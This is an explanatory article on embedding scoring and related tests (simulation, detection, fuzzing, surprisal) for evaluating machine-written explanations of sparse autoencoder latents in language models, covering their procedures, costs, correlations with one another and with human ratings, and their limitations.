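# Embedding scoring: a cheap test of automated explanations of sparse autoencoder latents

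## Explanations of latents and the language-model tests of them

Embedding scoring is a test that takes little compute and checks whether a short text correctly describes what one component inside a language model responds to. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as part of a pipeline in which language models write such descriptions and other language models check them.

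### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token by a vector of numbers, called activations. The individual entries of this vector, usually called neurons, are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that rewrites the vector in a form intended to be easier to interpret. Its encoder turns the vector into a far longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given token, and its decoder reconstructs the original vector from that list. Training reduces the reconstruction error.

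Each entry in the list is a latent (many papers call it a feature). Every latent has its own direction in the space of activations, and the SAE approximates the original vector x as a weighted sum of those directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i and zᵢ is its activation. A latent fires on a token when its zᵢ is above zero. The SAEs that Paulo and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, have about 16,000 or 131,000 latents per layer, and on average between 30 and 73 of them fire on a token.

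Researchers hope that each latent tracks one recognisable pattern in text. Training doesn't label the latents, so someone has to look at the places where a latent fires and work out what they share. Doing this by hand was already impractical for neurons, so in 2023 OpenAI released machine-written explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. SAEs have even more units to explain, with 131,000 latents at each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, or about 5.5 million in total.

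Machines can write explanations at that scale, but many are poor. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports a manual check of 50 latents from a Gemma 2 SAE, in which about 38% of the explanations failed. They were generated with Delphi, the software library that grew out of this work. The checking therefore has to be automated too, and most evaluation of SAEs still relies on an explaining model and a scoring model together, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026).

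### From activations to an explanation

The pipeline first runs the language model, with the SAE attached, over a large sample of ordinary text and records where every latent fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public web corpus, in passages of 256 tokens. Latents fire so rarely that even this sample had few examples of many of them. In the 131,000-latent SAEs, about 30% of the latents in a layer fired no more than 200 times in the whole sample, and 15% never fired. Much of this was due to the choice of text. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' own training data, only 1% never fired.

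For each latent, the software then cuts the text into contexts, which are passages of 32 tokens. A context is activating if the latent fires anywhere in it and non-activating otherwise. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the guide to Delphi, also describes splitting each latent's contexts into one set for writing the explanation and another for testing it.

The explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives 40 activating contexts and is instructed to describe briefly what they have in common. Brackets surround the tokens on which the latent fires, and the strength of each firing is listed after the context. One of the paper's example latents fires in contexts such as "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "and a return of responsibility". Its explanation begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and adds that such words often signal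 going back or switching state. This method would fail for a latent that depends on something 200 tokens earlier, because the contexts given to the explainer don't extend that far back. The authors left such latents for later work.

The choice of both the 40 contexts and the test contexts matters. The obvious choice is the contexts where the latent fires most strongly. The alternative is to rank all the activating contexts by strength, divide the ranking into ten equal parts (deciles), and draw the same number from each. Paulo and colleagues built their tests the second way, drawing ten contexts from each decile for a total of 100, and added 100 non-activating contexts.

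An explainer given only the strongest contexts tends to write too narrow an explanation. For one latent, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given contexts from the whole range of strengths, it also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A scorer sorted 74% of the test contexts correctly with the narrow explanation and 93% with the wide one. Weaker contexts can also make an explanation worse. For a latent about food and leftovers, they led the explainer to write vaguely about prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell from 89% to 54%. Averaged over many latents, the effect is small (median accuracy of 0.72 with the strongest contexts and 0.74 with deciles), so these two cases are better evidence of the kinds of error that can occur than of their frequency.

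### Simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring, the oldest of the tests. A language model reads the explanation and a context, and predicts how strongly the neuron or latent will fire at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the test to SAEs. They rescaled each latent's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the explanation from five strongly activating 64-token fragments, and GPT-3.5 predicted the activations on ten others. Five of those ten came from the strongest fragments and five were random, a mixture known as top-and-random.

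Take the directional latent and the words "We needed to go back", counting each word as one token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true activations are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 8, and that the simulating model, working from the explanation, predicts 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6. Pearson correlation measures how closely two such lists rise and fall together:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is the true activation, p is the prediction, and a bar marks a mean. The value of r is 1 when the predictions are an increasing linear function of the true activations, and about 0 when the two are unrelated. In the example, r is 0.92. A real score uses the tokens from all the test contexts in a single calculation.

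Even Bills and colleagues treated this correlation as a substitute for the test they preferred. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*, that test replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. It took too much compute to use widely.

### The explanation as a binary classifier

Paulo and colleagues depart from simulation, arguing that an explanation should work as a binary classifier. A reader who has the explanation should be able to sort contexts into those that activate the latent and those that don't.

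Their main reason is that latents rarely fire. They estimate that a latent fires in less than 0.01% of the contexts relevant to it, so a good explanation mostly describes when the latent does not fire. Simulation in its usual form barely tests this. In the protocol of Cunningham and colleagues, even the random fragments had to contain some variation in the latent's activation, so the latent fired somewhere in every fragment.

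A classifier's recall is the share of activating contexts it catches, and its precision is the share of the contexts it selects that are activating. If the explanation of the directional latent were "the word 'retreat'", recall would be low because the classifier would miss "circle back". If it were "any use of 'back' or 'return'", the classifier might also select "her back hurt" and "tax return", which would lower precision. A July 2024 blog post from EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, argues that simulation is biased toward recall. A test made up of contexts where the latent fires includes few of the contexts that an overly broad explanation would wrongly cover.

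There was already evidence that this happens. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of the top 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons, which GPT-4 itself had scored as well explained. When the explanations were used to predict when each neuron fires, precision was 0.64, so more than a third of the predicted firings did not occur. The study tested neurons rather than SAE latents, but the scores came from simulation.

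The other half of the argument is that ignoring strength costs little. Since a latent is nearly always at zero, the authors reason, most of the variance in its activations should be within reach of a crude predictor that gives the latent's average nonzero value where it fires and zero elsewhere. The invented prediction for "We needed to go back" was exactly such a predictor: it put 6, the average of 4 and 8, on both firing words, and it captured 84% of the variance (0.92 squared). In general, a predictor that gets every firing right but knows nothing about strength captures this share:

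(1 − q) / (1 − q + κ²)

where q is the fraction of tokens on which the latent fires and κ is the standard deviation of its nonzero activations divided by their mean. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, proves the formula for a latent that fires only at the middle token of each context, and the same algebra covers any pattern of firing. For a rare latent q is close to zero and the share is close to 1/(1 + κ²). That gives 80% when κ is 0.5 and only half when κ is 1. So rarity does not settle the matter by itself. The argument also needs the strengths to bunch fairly closely around their mean.

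### Detection and fuzzing

Detection scoring applies the classifier view most directly. The scorer, again Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in the main experiments, is given the explanation and five contexts in shuffled order, and returns 1 for each context it predicts will activate the latent and 0 for the others. In the paper's illustration for the directional latent, the five contexts (shortened for display) are "We needed to go back", "The term 'regression' was", "game species were driven", "baritone Christopher Dylan" and "except for students entering". The scorer returns 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The last context shows that an explanation can be ambiguous, since "entering" seems to be a verb of directional movement.

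The score is the scorer's accuracy over all the test contexts. When the numbers of activating and non-activating contexts differ, the usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds. Guessing gives 0.5. The median detection score was 0.74 for latents with their own explanations and 0.51 when the authors paired them with other latents' explanations.

Fuzzing scoring applies the same yes-or-no question to individual tokens. The scorer sees contexts with some tokens in brackets and decides for each context whether every marked token fits the explanation. For the directional latent, a correct item might be "were forced to retreat" with "retreat" marked, and an incorrect one "baritone Christopher Dylan" with "Christopher" marked. The median score was 0.76.

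The difficulty of the test depends on how the incorrect items are made. In its 2024 post, EleutherAI made them by marking the wrong words in activating contexts, and the scorers did badly at spotting them. The version that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, runs today marks random tokens in non-activating contexts instead. This is easier because the scorer can often reject an item based on its subject matter, regardless of which token is marked.

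The marks can also reveal the answer. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 latents of GPT-2 small, reconstructing the marks from the site's code. The activating contexts there are cut so that the strongest firing usually falls on the middle token. A rule that doesn't use the explanation and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. On the few items where the rule was wrong, the models rarely gave the same answer as the rule, so they were probably not exploiting it. Still, a high fuzzing score on such data is weaker evidence for an explanation than it appears. Detection does not have this problem because it shows no marks.

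### What the binary view gives up

Sorting contexts by whether a latent fires ignores how strongly it fires. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) objects to this step in other methods because reducing a neuron's graded activation to yes or no loses information. In detection, a context on which the directional latent fires very weakly counts as much as one on which it fires at full strength. This is a problem because EleutherAI found that weak firings tend to be less related to the concept a latent otherwise tracks, and sampling by deciles guarantees that they make up a good part of every test.

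Tests of whole contexts also do not identify where in the context the latent fires. If the scorer correctly accepts "We needed to go back", the result does not show whether the latent fires on "go", on "back" or on both. Paulo and colleagues call detection more forgiving than simulation for this reason, and recommend running it with fuzzing.

The argument for the binary view rests on activating contexts being extremely rare, but the tests built on it use equal numbers of activating and non-activating contexts. A scorer that accepts 90% of activating contexts and wrongly accepts 5% of the others would have a precision of about 95% on the balanced test. In running text where one context in 10,000 is activating, only about one in 550 of the contexts it accepts would be activating. A balanced score can still rank explanations against each other, but it gives very little information about how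 reliably an explanation would pick out a latent's activations in running text.

Two more of the paper's tests also treat contexts as either activating or non-activating, but don't ask a model for explicit verdicts. Surprisal scoring measures how much the probability a language model assigns to a context increases when the explanation precedes it instead of a dummy text, and checks whether the increase is larger for activating contexts. Embedding scoring compares the vector of the explanation with the vector of each context, and needs no generative model.

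## How embedding scoring works and what it costs

Searching by meaning is a standard computing task that involves ranking a collection of documents by their relevance to a short query. Paulo and colleagues treat the explanation of a latent as the query and the contexts as the documents. If the explanation is good, the contexts that activate the latent should rank near the top. In the paper's example, the explanation concerns positions in American football, so a fragment about the tight end Rob Gronkowski should rank above one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

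Embedding scoring was a late addition to the project. EleutherAI's July 2024 blog post did not include it, and only suggested, as future work, using BERT, an older text encoder from Google, to find sentences with similar embeddings.

### The procedure

Scoring one explanation of one latent takes five steps.

1. Collect the test contexts. The main experiments use 100 activating and 100 random non-activating ones, as for detection.
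2. Run every context through the embedding model, which turns each into a single vector.
3. Put the explanation behind the instruction "Retrieve sentences that could be related to the interpretation" and run the result through the same model. This gives the query vector.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the query vector and each context vector.
5. Compute the AUROC of those similarities, which is the score.

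Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. For a query vector q and a context vector c it is

cos(q, c) = Σ qᵢcᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² · √Σcᵢ²)

where the sums run over the entries of the vectors. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Paulo and colleagues call their embedding model Stella-400M, after its 400 million parameters. The name matches NovaSearch's *stella_en_400M_v5*, which is free to download. According to its documentation, that model computes one vector per token, averages the vectors over the whole text, and passes the average through a final linear layer, which outputs 1,024 numbers by default. A 32-token context is well within the model's recommended maximum of 512 tokens.

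Stella takes queries with an instruction that describes the search and documents without one, so only the explanation gets a prefix in step 3. NovaSearch supplies two ready-made instructions, one for web search and one for finding texts of similar meaning, and recommends them for most purposes because they cover the vast majority of the training data. Paulo and colleagues kept the format but wrote their own instruction. This is a reasonable choice, because an explanation such as "verbs denoting directional movement" is neither a question that a passage could answer nor a paraphrase of any passage, but the new instruction differs from those used in most of the model's training.

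They chose Stella because it did well for its size on MTEB, a standard collection of tests for embedding models. They also tried a model with 7 billion parameters, more than 17 times as many as Stella, but it did not significantly improve the scores. The smaller model let them use more contexts in the same computing time. They consider the question under-investigated. A single comparison can't show whether a different kind of embedding model, or one trained for this task, would do better.

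### From similarities to a score

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of all possible pairs of one activating and one non-activating context in which the activating context has the higher similarity. A tie counts as half. With 100 contexts of each kind, there are 10,000 pairs.

The following example uses the latent for directional movement from the previous section. The similarities and two of the non-activating contexts are invented.

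| Context | Activates the latent? | Similarity to the explanation | Non-activating contexts ranked below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "were forced to retreat" | yes | 0.62 | 4 |
| "want to quickly circle back" | yes | 0.55 | 4 |
| "except for students entering" | no | 0.50 | |
| "We needed to go back" | yes | 0.48 | 3 |
| "the bus leaves at noon" | no | 0.35 | |
| "and a return of responsibility" | yes | 0.31 | 2 |
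| "a recipe for lentil soup" | no | 0.28 | |
| "baritone Christopher Dylan" | no | 0.22 | |

Of the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 are in the right order, so the score is 13/16, or 0.81. In two of the three errors, the ambiguous phrase about students entering outranks an activating context. In the third, the phrase about responsibility, which uses "return" in an abstract sense, ranks below the phrase about the bus.

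The score depends only on the order of the similarities, so adding 0.2 to all eight numbers would leave it at 0.81. This is useful because cosine similarities from an embedding model have no natural cut-off. In NovaSearch's demonstration, a question about reducing stress has a similarity of 0.84 with a passage on that subject and still 0.30 with a passage about green tea. A fixed rule such as "above 0.5 means activating" could fail for an explanation whose similarities were all low, even if they ranked the contexts perfectly.

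The drawback is that an AUROC isn't on the same scale as the accuracy used to score detection and fuzzing. In the example, the AUROC is 0.81, but the best possible accuracy is 0.75 because no cut-off sorts more than six of the eight contexts correctly. The AUROC is typically the higher of the two. If the two groups of similarities followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.67 would correspond to a best accuracy of about 0.62.

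That figure of 0.67 is roughly the median embedding score that Paulo and colleagues report for explanations written by Llama 3.1 70B. When they paired latents with explanations at random, the median was 0.51, close to chance, so the score responds to whether an explanation belongs to its latent. But a single score near 0.57 is weak evidence of whether an explanation is any good, because the two distributions overlap there. A quarter of Llama's explanations scored 0.57 or less, and a quarter of the randomly paired ones scored 0.57 or more.

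Some of the overlap is sampling noise. For an explanation that has nothing to do with the ranking, the standard error of an AUROC is

√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

where m and n are the numbers of activating and non-activating contexts. With 100 of each it is 0.041, which would put the middle half of the random scores between about 0.47 and 0.53. The range in the paper is wider, from 0.44 to 0.57. The likely reason is that a wrong explanation is seldom neutral: one about computer code will sit closer to the contexts of any latent that fires mostly in technical text, and further from those of a latent that fires in fiction. Raising the numbers to 1,000 contexts of each kind would cut the standard error to 0.013, but it would not remove this second source of variation.

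### Tokens and dollars

The main argument for embedding scoring is its low cost. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of each test with 100 contexts per latent. The dollar figures for the other tests assume Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, at 2024 prices.

| Test | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens per latent | Dollars per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | none | about 50 |
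| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | 588 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | 676 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | 3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | 18,700 |

Simulation has two versions. The cheaper one gets all the predictions in a single pass, but it needs the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens in its prompt. Providers of leading closed models do not release these, so anyone using such a model has to use the other version, which gets the predictions token by token.

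At 4,000 tokens per latent, embedding scoring needs 400 million tokens for 100,000 latents. That costs $52 at $0.13 per million tokens, which the paper rounds to $50. The 4,000 is a generous estimate, since 100 contexts of 32 tokens contain 3,200 tokens and the explanation adds only a few dozen.

Detection uses the same contexts but more than four times as many tokens, because every call repeats the instructions and worked examples. The scorer judges five contexts per call, so 100 contexts take 20 calls. The repeated material accounts for 11,900 of the 17,000 input tokens. A provider that caches repeated text may charge less for it, but the table does not include this discount.

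At the table's rates, scoring explanations for all 5.5 million latents in the larger Gemma 2 9B SAEs would cost about $2,900 with embedding, $32,000 with detection and $1 million with token-by-token simulation. Detection with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger closed model at the time, would have cost $5,500 per 100,000 latents, or roughly $300,000 for the full set.

OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* still costs $0.13 per million tokens, and the company's smaller embedding model costs $0.02. The paper's own scorer has since become more expensive. *Meta: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct*, its price page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, lists it at $0.72 per million tokens, with only one remaining host. Newer small models have become very cheap. DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing*, a cloud company's price list dated 1 December 2026, lists both GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI and Claude Haiku 5.5 from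 Anthropic at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. It also lists gte-large-en-v1.5, one of the models from which NovaSearch trained Stella, at $0.09 as part of a document-search service.

Applying these prices to the paper's token counts gives the following costs.

| Test and model | Dollars per million tokens | Dollars per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1,241 |
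| Detection, GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 input, 0.50 output | 182 |
| Embedding, text-embedding-3-large | 0.13 | 52 |
| Embedding, gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.09 | 36 |
| Embedding, text-embedding-3-small | 0.02 | 8 |

With the paper's scorer, detection now costs about 24 times as much as embedding with OpenAI's large model, up from 11 times in 2024. With the cheapest current scorers in the table, it costs 3.5 times as much. This assumes that the newer models answer directly, as Llama did, because any reasoning they wrote first would be billed as output. Most research budgets can cover the resulting $182 for 100,000 latents, so the price argument for replacing detection with embeddings is weaker than it was when the paper appeared.

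These prices also don't show how little computing the embedding model needs, because commercial rates don't follow model size closely. As a rule of thumb, running a network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Embedding 4,000 tokens with Stella therefore takes around 3 trillion operations, while detection with a 70-billion-parameter model takes around 2,400 trillion, about 750 times as many. If the detection scorer processed the repeated instructions only once, the ratio would still be over 200.

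Researchers who run their own models benefit directly from this difference. DigitalOcean rents out an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, for $4.41 an hour. If it sustained 200 trillion operations per second, it would embed the full 400 million tokens in under half an hour, for about $2.

### Reusing the context vectors

In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and the contexts together, so it must judge every context again for each new explanation. An embedding model processes them separately. The vector of a context such as "We needed to go back" doesn't depend on the explanation, so software can store it and reuse it.

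Suppose a researcher wants to compare ten candidate explanations of one latent on 200 contexts of 32 tokens each. The model embeds the contexts once, which takes 6,400 tokens. Each explanation with its instruction adds about 50 tokens, so the total is roughly 7,000. Detection needs 17,000 input tokens per 100 contexts for each explanation, or 340,000 in total. This figure ignores prompt caching, but even without the repeated instructions, detection would need about 102,000 tokens, about 15 times the embedding total.

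The gap widens with each further candidate explanation, which adds 50 tokens in one case and 34,000 in the other. The smaller increment suits the score's intended use, since Paulo and colleagues want it for revising explanations quickly. EleutherAI had already proposed, in its July post, a loop in which the explainer is repeatedly given its earlier explanations with their scores and tries to improve on them, which requires calling the scorer many times for each latent.

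The same reasoning applies across latents. All the contexts in the paper come from one sample of 10 million tokens, so the estimate of 400 million tokens for 100,000 latents amounts to embedding that sample 40 times. Cutting the sample into fixed 32-token contexts would produce 312,500 contexts. Embedding them all once would cost $1.30 at OpenAI's higher price, and the vectors would take up about 1.3 gigabytes. The test contexts for every latent in every layer could then come from this one store. Embedding the explanations of 100,000 latents would add 5 million tokens, or $0.65, for a total of about $2 instead of $52.

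With such a store, there would be little reason to stop at 200 contexts, because comparing one explanation with all 312,500 vectors takes about 320 million multiplications, fewer than passing one token through Stella. The score could then cover every recorded activation of a latent. The researcher could also check how many of the top-ranked contexts activate the latent when activating contexts appear at their natural frequency, which a balanced test cannot show. Paulo and colleagues similarly write that the method's speed makes it possible to evaluate a larger part of the activation distribution.

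### The scorer in Delphi

The Delphi library includes embedding scoring as a secondary option. According to EleutherAI's guide to Delphi, the scorer runs a small model directly through `sentence_transformers`, a widely used Python package for embedding models. So it doesn't need vLLM, the software Delphi uses to run large language models locally. The guide refers users to an example script for the set-up, `embedding.py`, in the experiments folder.

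The guide's command for the default pipeline uses Llama 3.1 70B to write explanations for 100 latents of a small model. Because the command includes the option `--scorers detection`, it scores the explanations only by detection and produces no embedding scores. To reproduce the paper's own scores, users have to switch to a legacy branch of the code, `article_version`, because the main version has since changed.

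## Agreement with other scores and with human judgement

A score that takes little compute can replace one that takes more only if the two rank explanations in roughly the same order. Paulo and colleagues checked this on 800 explanations of latents from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, using the SAEs with 131,000 latents per layer. They scored every explanation on 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts. They used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for detection, fuzzing and simulation, the base version of the same model for surprisal, and Stella for the embeddings.

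### Tests of contexts and tests of tokens

The comparison uses Spearman correlation, which depends only on order. Each score ranks the explanations from 1 to n, and the Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of explanation i. The value is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If two scores order four explanations identically except for swapping the top two, ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Ranks suit this comparison because an AUROC and an accuracy are on different scales.

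| | Detection | Surprisal | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Detection | | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Surprisal | | | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | | | 0.75 |

Embedding, detection and surprisal scoring all test whether an explanation fits a context as a whole, and agree fairly well with one another. Fuzzing and simulation depend on which tokens activate the latent, and correlate with each other at 0.75. Correlations between the two groups are mostly low, because an explanation can pick out the right contexts without making clear which word in them activates the latent.

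Detection is the exception, with a correlation of 0.73 with fuzzing. The two tests give the same Llama model nearly the same prompt, and a fuzzing scorer can often reject an item from its subject matter alone. Embedding scoring uses neither that model nor that prompt, and its correlation with fuzzing is much lower.

The highest correlation in the table is 0.79, between embedding and surprisal. In Paulo and colleagues' results, simulation has a lower average correlation with the other scores (0.41) than surprisal does (0.47), although they write that surprisal correlates least. Embedding and surprisal probably agree because both compare the explanation with all the words of a context. The token on which the latent fires contributes one of about 32 terms to the change in probability in surprisal, and one of about 32 token vectors to the average in Stella.

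Sampling noise in the embedding scores explains little of their low correlation with simulation. The middle half of these scores runs from 0.57 to 0.80, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.17 if the distribution is roughly normal. The sampling error with 100 contexts of each kind is about 0.04. Noise of that size makes up 6% of the scores' variance and would lower their correlation with simulation by about 3%.

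A weak simulator explains some of the low correlation between embedding and simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues ran simulation with both Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a separate set of 100 latents. The correlation between embedding and simulation scores rose from 0.14 with Llama to 0.21 with Claude, and the correlations for the other three tests rose by similar amounts. The authors expect that Claude would also have raised the correlations on the full set of 800 latents. Both 0.14 and 0.21 are below the 0.28 from the full set, but with 100 latents the 95% interval around 0.14 runs from about −0.06 to 0.33, so the difference could be due to chance.

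### Human ratings

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to judge how well explanations matched contexts. Raters chose one of four grades: unrelated to the text, vaguely related, present in the text but incomplete, and "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". The study covered 81 explanations and 700 contexts, and each explanation's rating is its average grade over at least five contexts.

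The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. The usual approximation for 81 pairs gives 95% intervals of about 0.56 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.11 to 0.50 for embedding, so the gap between those two is unlikely to be due to chance. The order of fuzzing, simulation and detection is uncertain.

The wording of the scale may give token-level tests an advantage. Only the top grade mentions token activation, so a rater who reads the scale literally will not give that grade to an explanation that describes the context well but the firing token badly. Fuzzing and simulation also give such explanations lower scores. But this can't be the main reason for embedding's low figure, because detection doesn't test which token fires either, and it still matches simulation. Unlike detection, embedding and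 surprisal don't have a language model read the explanation and the context together and decide whether the explanation applies.

Another difference between the ratings and the scores may matter more. The raters graded how an explanation related to a given text, while in all the automated tests except simulation, a scorer has to tell two kinds of items apart. Paulo and colleagues do not report whether the raters saw any non-activating contexts. If they saw none, an overly broad explanation could earn high grades, and a score that penalised it would appear to conflict with human judgement.

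Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, acknowledge that the earlier raters and scorers were not doing exactly the same task. In their study, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did intruder detection, picking the one context of five that does not activate a latent. Their accuracies correlated at 0.84 over 56 latents, while an embedding-based test that uses no explanations reached only 0.48. Giving people and models the same task improves agreement, though this study tested latents rather than explanations.

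### Two latents on which the scores disagree

Latent 8 in layer 24 has a simulation score of 0.73 and an embedding score of 0.43. Its explanation begins "Prevalence of logical operators and conjunctions in text" and then mentions addition, contrast and comparison. In one activating context, "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs", the latent fires only on "plus", as the simulator predicted. The simulator was also correct on two sentences containing "Plus", one about potato bread and the other about a comic-book artist.

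These three contexts share a word but are about different subjects. A vector that averages over all the tokens mostly reflects those subjects (building costs, baking or comics), none of which resembles a description of logical operators. The embedding model therefore ranked the activating contexts no higher than random ones. The score of 0.43 is less than two standard errors below chance. Anyone sorting explanations by embedding score would have discarded this one, although Llama could use it to find the right word.

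Latent 10 in layer 16 shows the opposite pattern, with an embedding score of 0.74 and a simulation score of 0.04. Its explanation covers verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or "indicate direction, movement, or progression". In one passage the latent fires in "three months to close down". The simulator missed this and predicted activity on "waited" and on the "to" before "speak" in "Everybody waited for Mr. Smith to speak".

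According to Paulo and colleagues, most of the latent's activating contexts mention motion, and the embedding model detected this. The score of 0.74 correctly reflects that the explanation describes the kind of text in which the latent fires. But a reader would learn almost nothing from the explanation about what triggers the latent, and could not tell this from the embedding score, which is above the median of 0.67.

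Token-level tests can also give the same explanation very different scores. An explanation about URLs with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked links from other marked text, while for simulation it had to predict which parts of a URL the latent fires on. So a low correlation with simulation is partly due to simulation being a more demanding task.

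### When the choice of score changes a conclusion

Researchers often use these scores to choose between methods of writing explanations. Paulo and colleagues compared several of these methods on more than 500 latents. The table gives median scores before and after four changes to the explainer.

| Change | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 example contexts to 40 | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.68 |
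| Llama 8B to Llama 70B | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| Direct answer to step-by-step reasoning | 0.76 to 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.65 |
| Strongest contexts to deciles | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.68 |

All three scores are higher when the explainer is larger and when it sees more examples, but they rank the ways of choosing those examples differently. Explanations written from the contexts that activate the latent most strongly have the lowest median fuzzing score of the sampling methods tested and the highest median embedding score. Whether to follow the paper's advice to sample from the whole range of activations therefore depends on which score a researcher trusts.

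The interquartile ranges overlap heavily. For embedding, they are 0.58 to 0.80 with the strongest contexts and 0.57 to 0.80 with deciles. If the groups were independent samples of 500, the standard error of the difference between medians would be about 0.013 for embedding and 0.011 for fuzzing. The fuzzing gap of 0.04 is well above its standard error, but the embedding gap of 0.02 could be due to chance. Fuzzing scores therefore show a clear benefit that embedding scores do not, and the apparent reversal in the embedding scores may or may not be real.

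However, a reversal would make sense, because an embedding model can match a narrow explanation, like the one about food and leftovers, to texts on its subject. The vague description of grammar that sampling by deciles produced for the same latent is harder to match, because grammar affects a context's vector less than subject does.

In one comparison, embedding scores agreed more closely with simulation scores than with fuzzing or detection scores. Paulo and colleagues wrote explanations of 100 latents by hand. These had the highest median embedding score (0.71, against 0.70 for Claude's explanations and 0.67 for Llama 70B's) and the highest simulation score (0.36, against 0.30 and 0.29). On both fuzzing and detection, all three sets scored within 0.01 of each other. This suggests that embedding scores may reflect some qualities of an explanation that fuzzing and detection miss, but the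 evidence is tentative because the medians come from sets of different sizes.

### Sorting and revising explanations

Besides quick revision, Paulo and colleagues recommend embedding scores for roughly separating bad explanations from good ones, so that researchers can improve the bad ones. We can use the human study to estimate how well this sorting works, by asking how many explanations in the half with the lowest embedding scores people would also place in the worse half.

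The answer follows from the Spearman correlation if the scores and ratings are jointly normal, or would be after a rescaling that keeps their order. The Spearman correlation ρ then corresponds to a Pearson correlation of

r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

Two jointly normal variables both fall below their medians with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Dividing by 1/2, the probability that the first one does, gives the share of one lower half that also lies in the other:

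share = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Out of 1,000 explanations, the 500 with the lowest embedding scores would include about 304 from the half that people rate worse, a share of 61% (ρ = 0.32, which gives r = 0.33). The share is 75%, or about 375 explanations, for fuzzing (ρ = 0.69, which gives r = 0.71) and 71% for detection. Sorting at random gives 50%. The human study is uncertain enough that embedding's true share could be anywhere from 54% to 67%.

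The normality assumption is rough, since averages of a few grades on a four-point scale produce many ties. Even so, sorting by embedding score is clearly a weak substitute for human judgement. It works better as a first pass before detection. The correlation of 0.71 between embedding and detection scores implies that 76% of the lower half by embedding score is also in the lower half by detection score.

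None of these figures directly measures how well embedding scores work for revision. The correlations compare explanations of different latents, whereas revision compares explanations of the same latent. The score could be more useful for revision because some latents are harder to score well on than others. An explanation of a latent that fires on "plus" may score poorly however accurate it is, but this handicap cancels out when comparing two explanations of that latent. Both explanations can also be tested on the same contexts, which removes some of the noise.

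Repeatedly revising explanations to raise their embedding scores risks exploiting the score's biases. An explainer rewarded for embedding similarity could learn to describe the usual subject matter of the contexts instead of the word that triggers the latent. The comparison of sampling methods suggests that this may happen. A direct test would be to collect several explanations of each latent and check whether people prefer the one with the highest embedding score.

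### Reliability of the comparison scores

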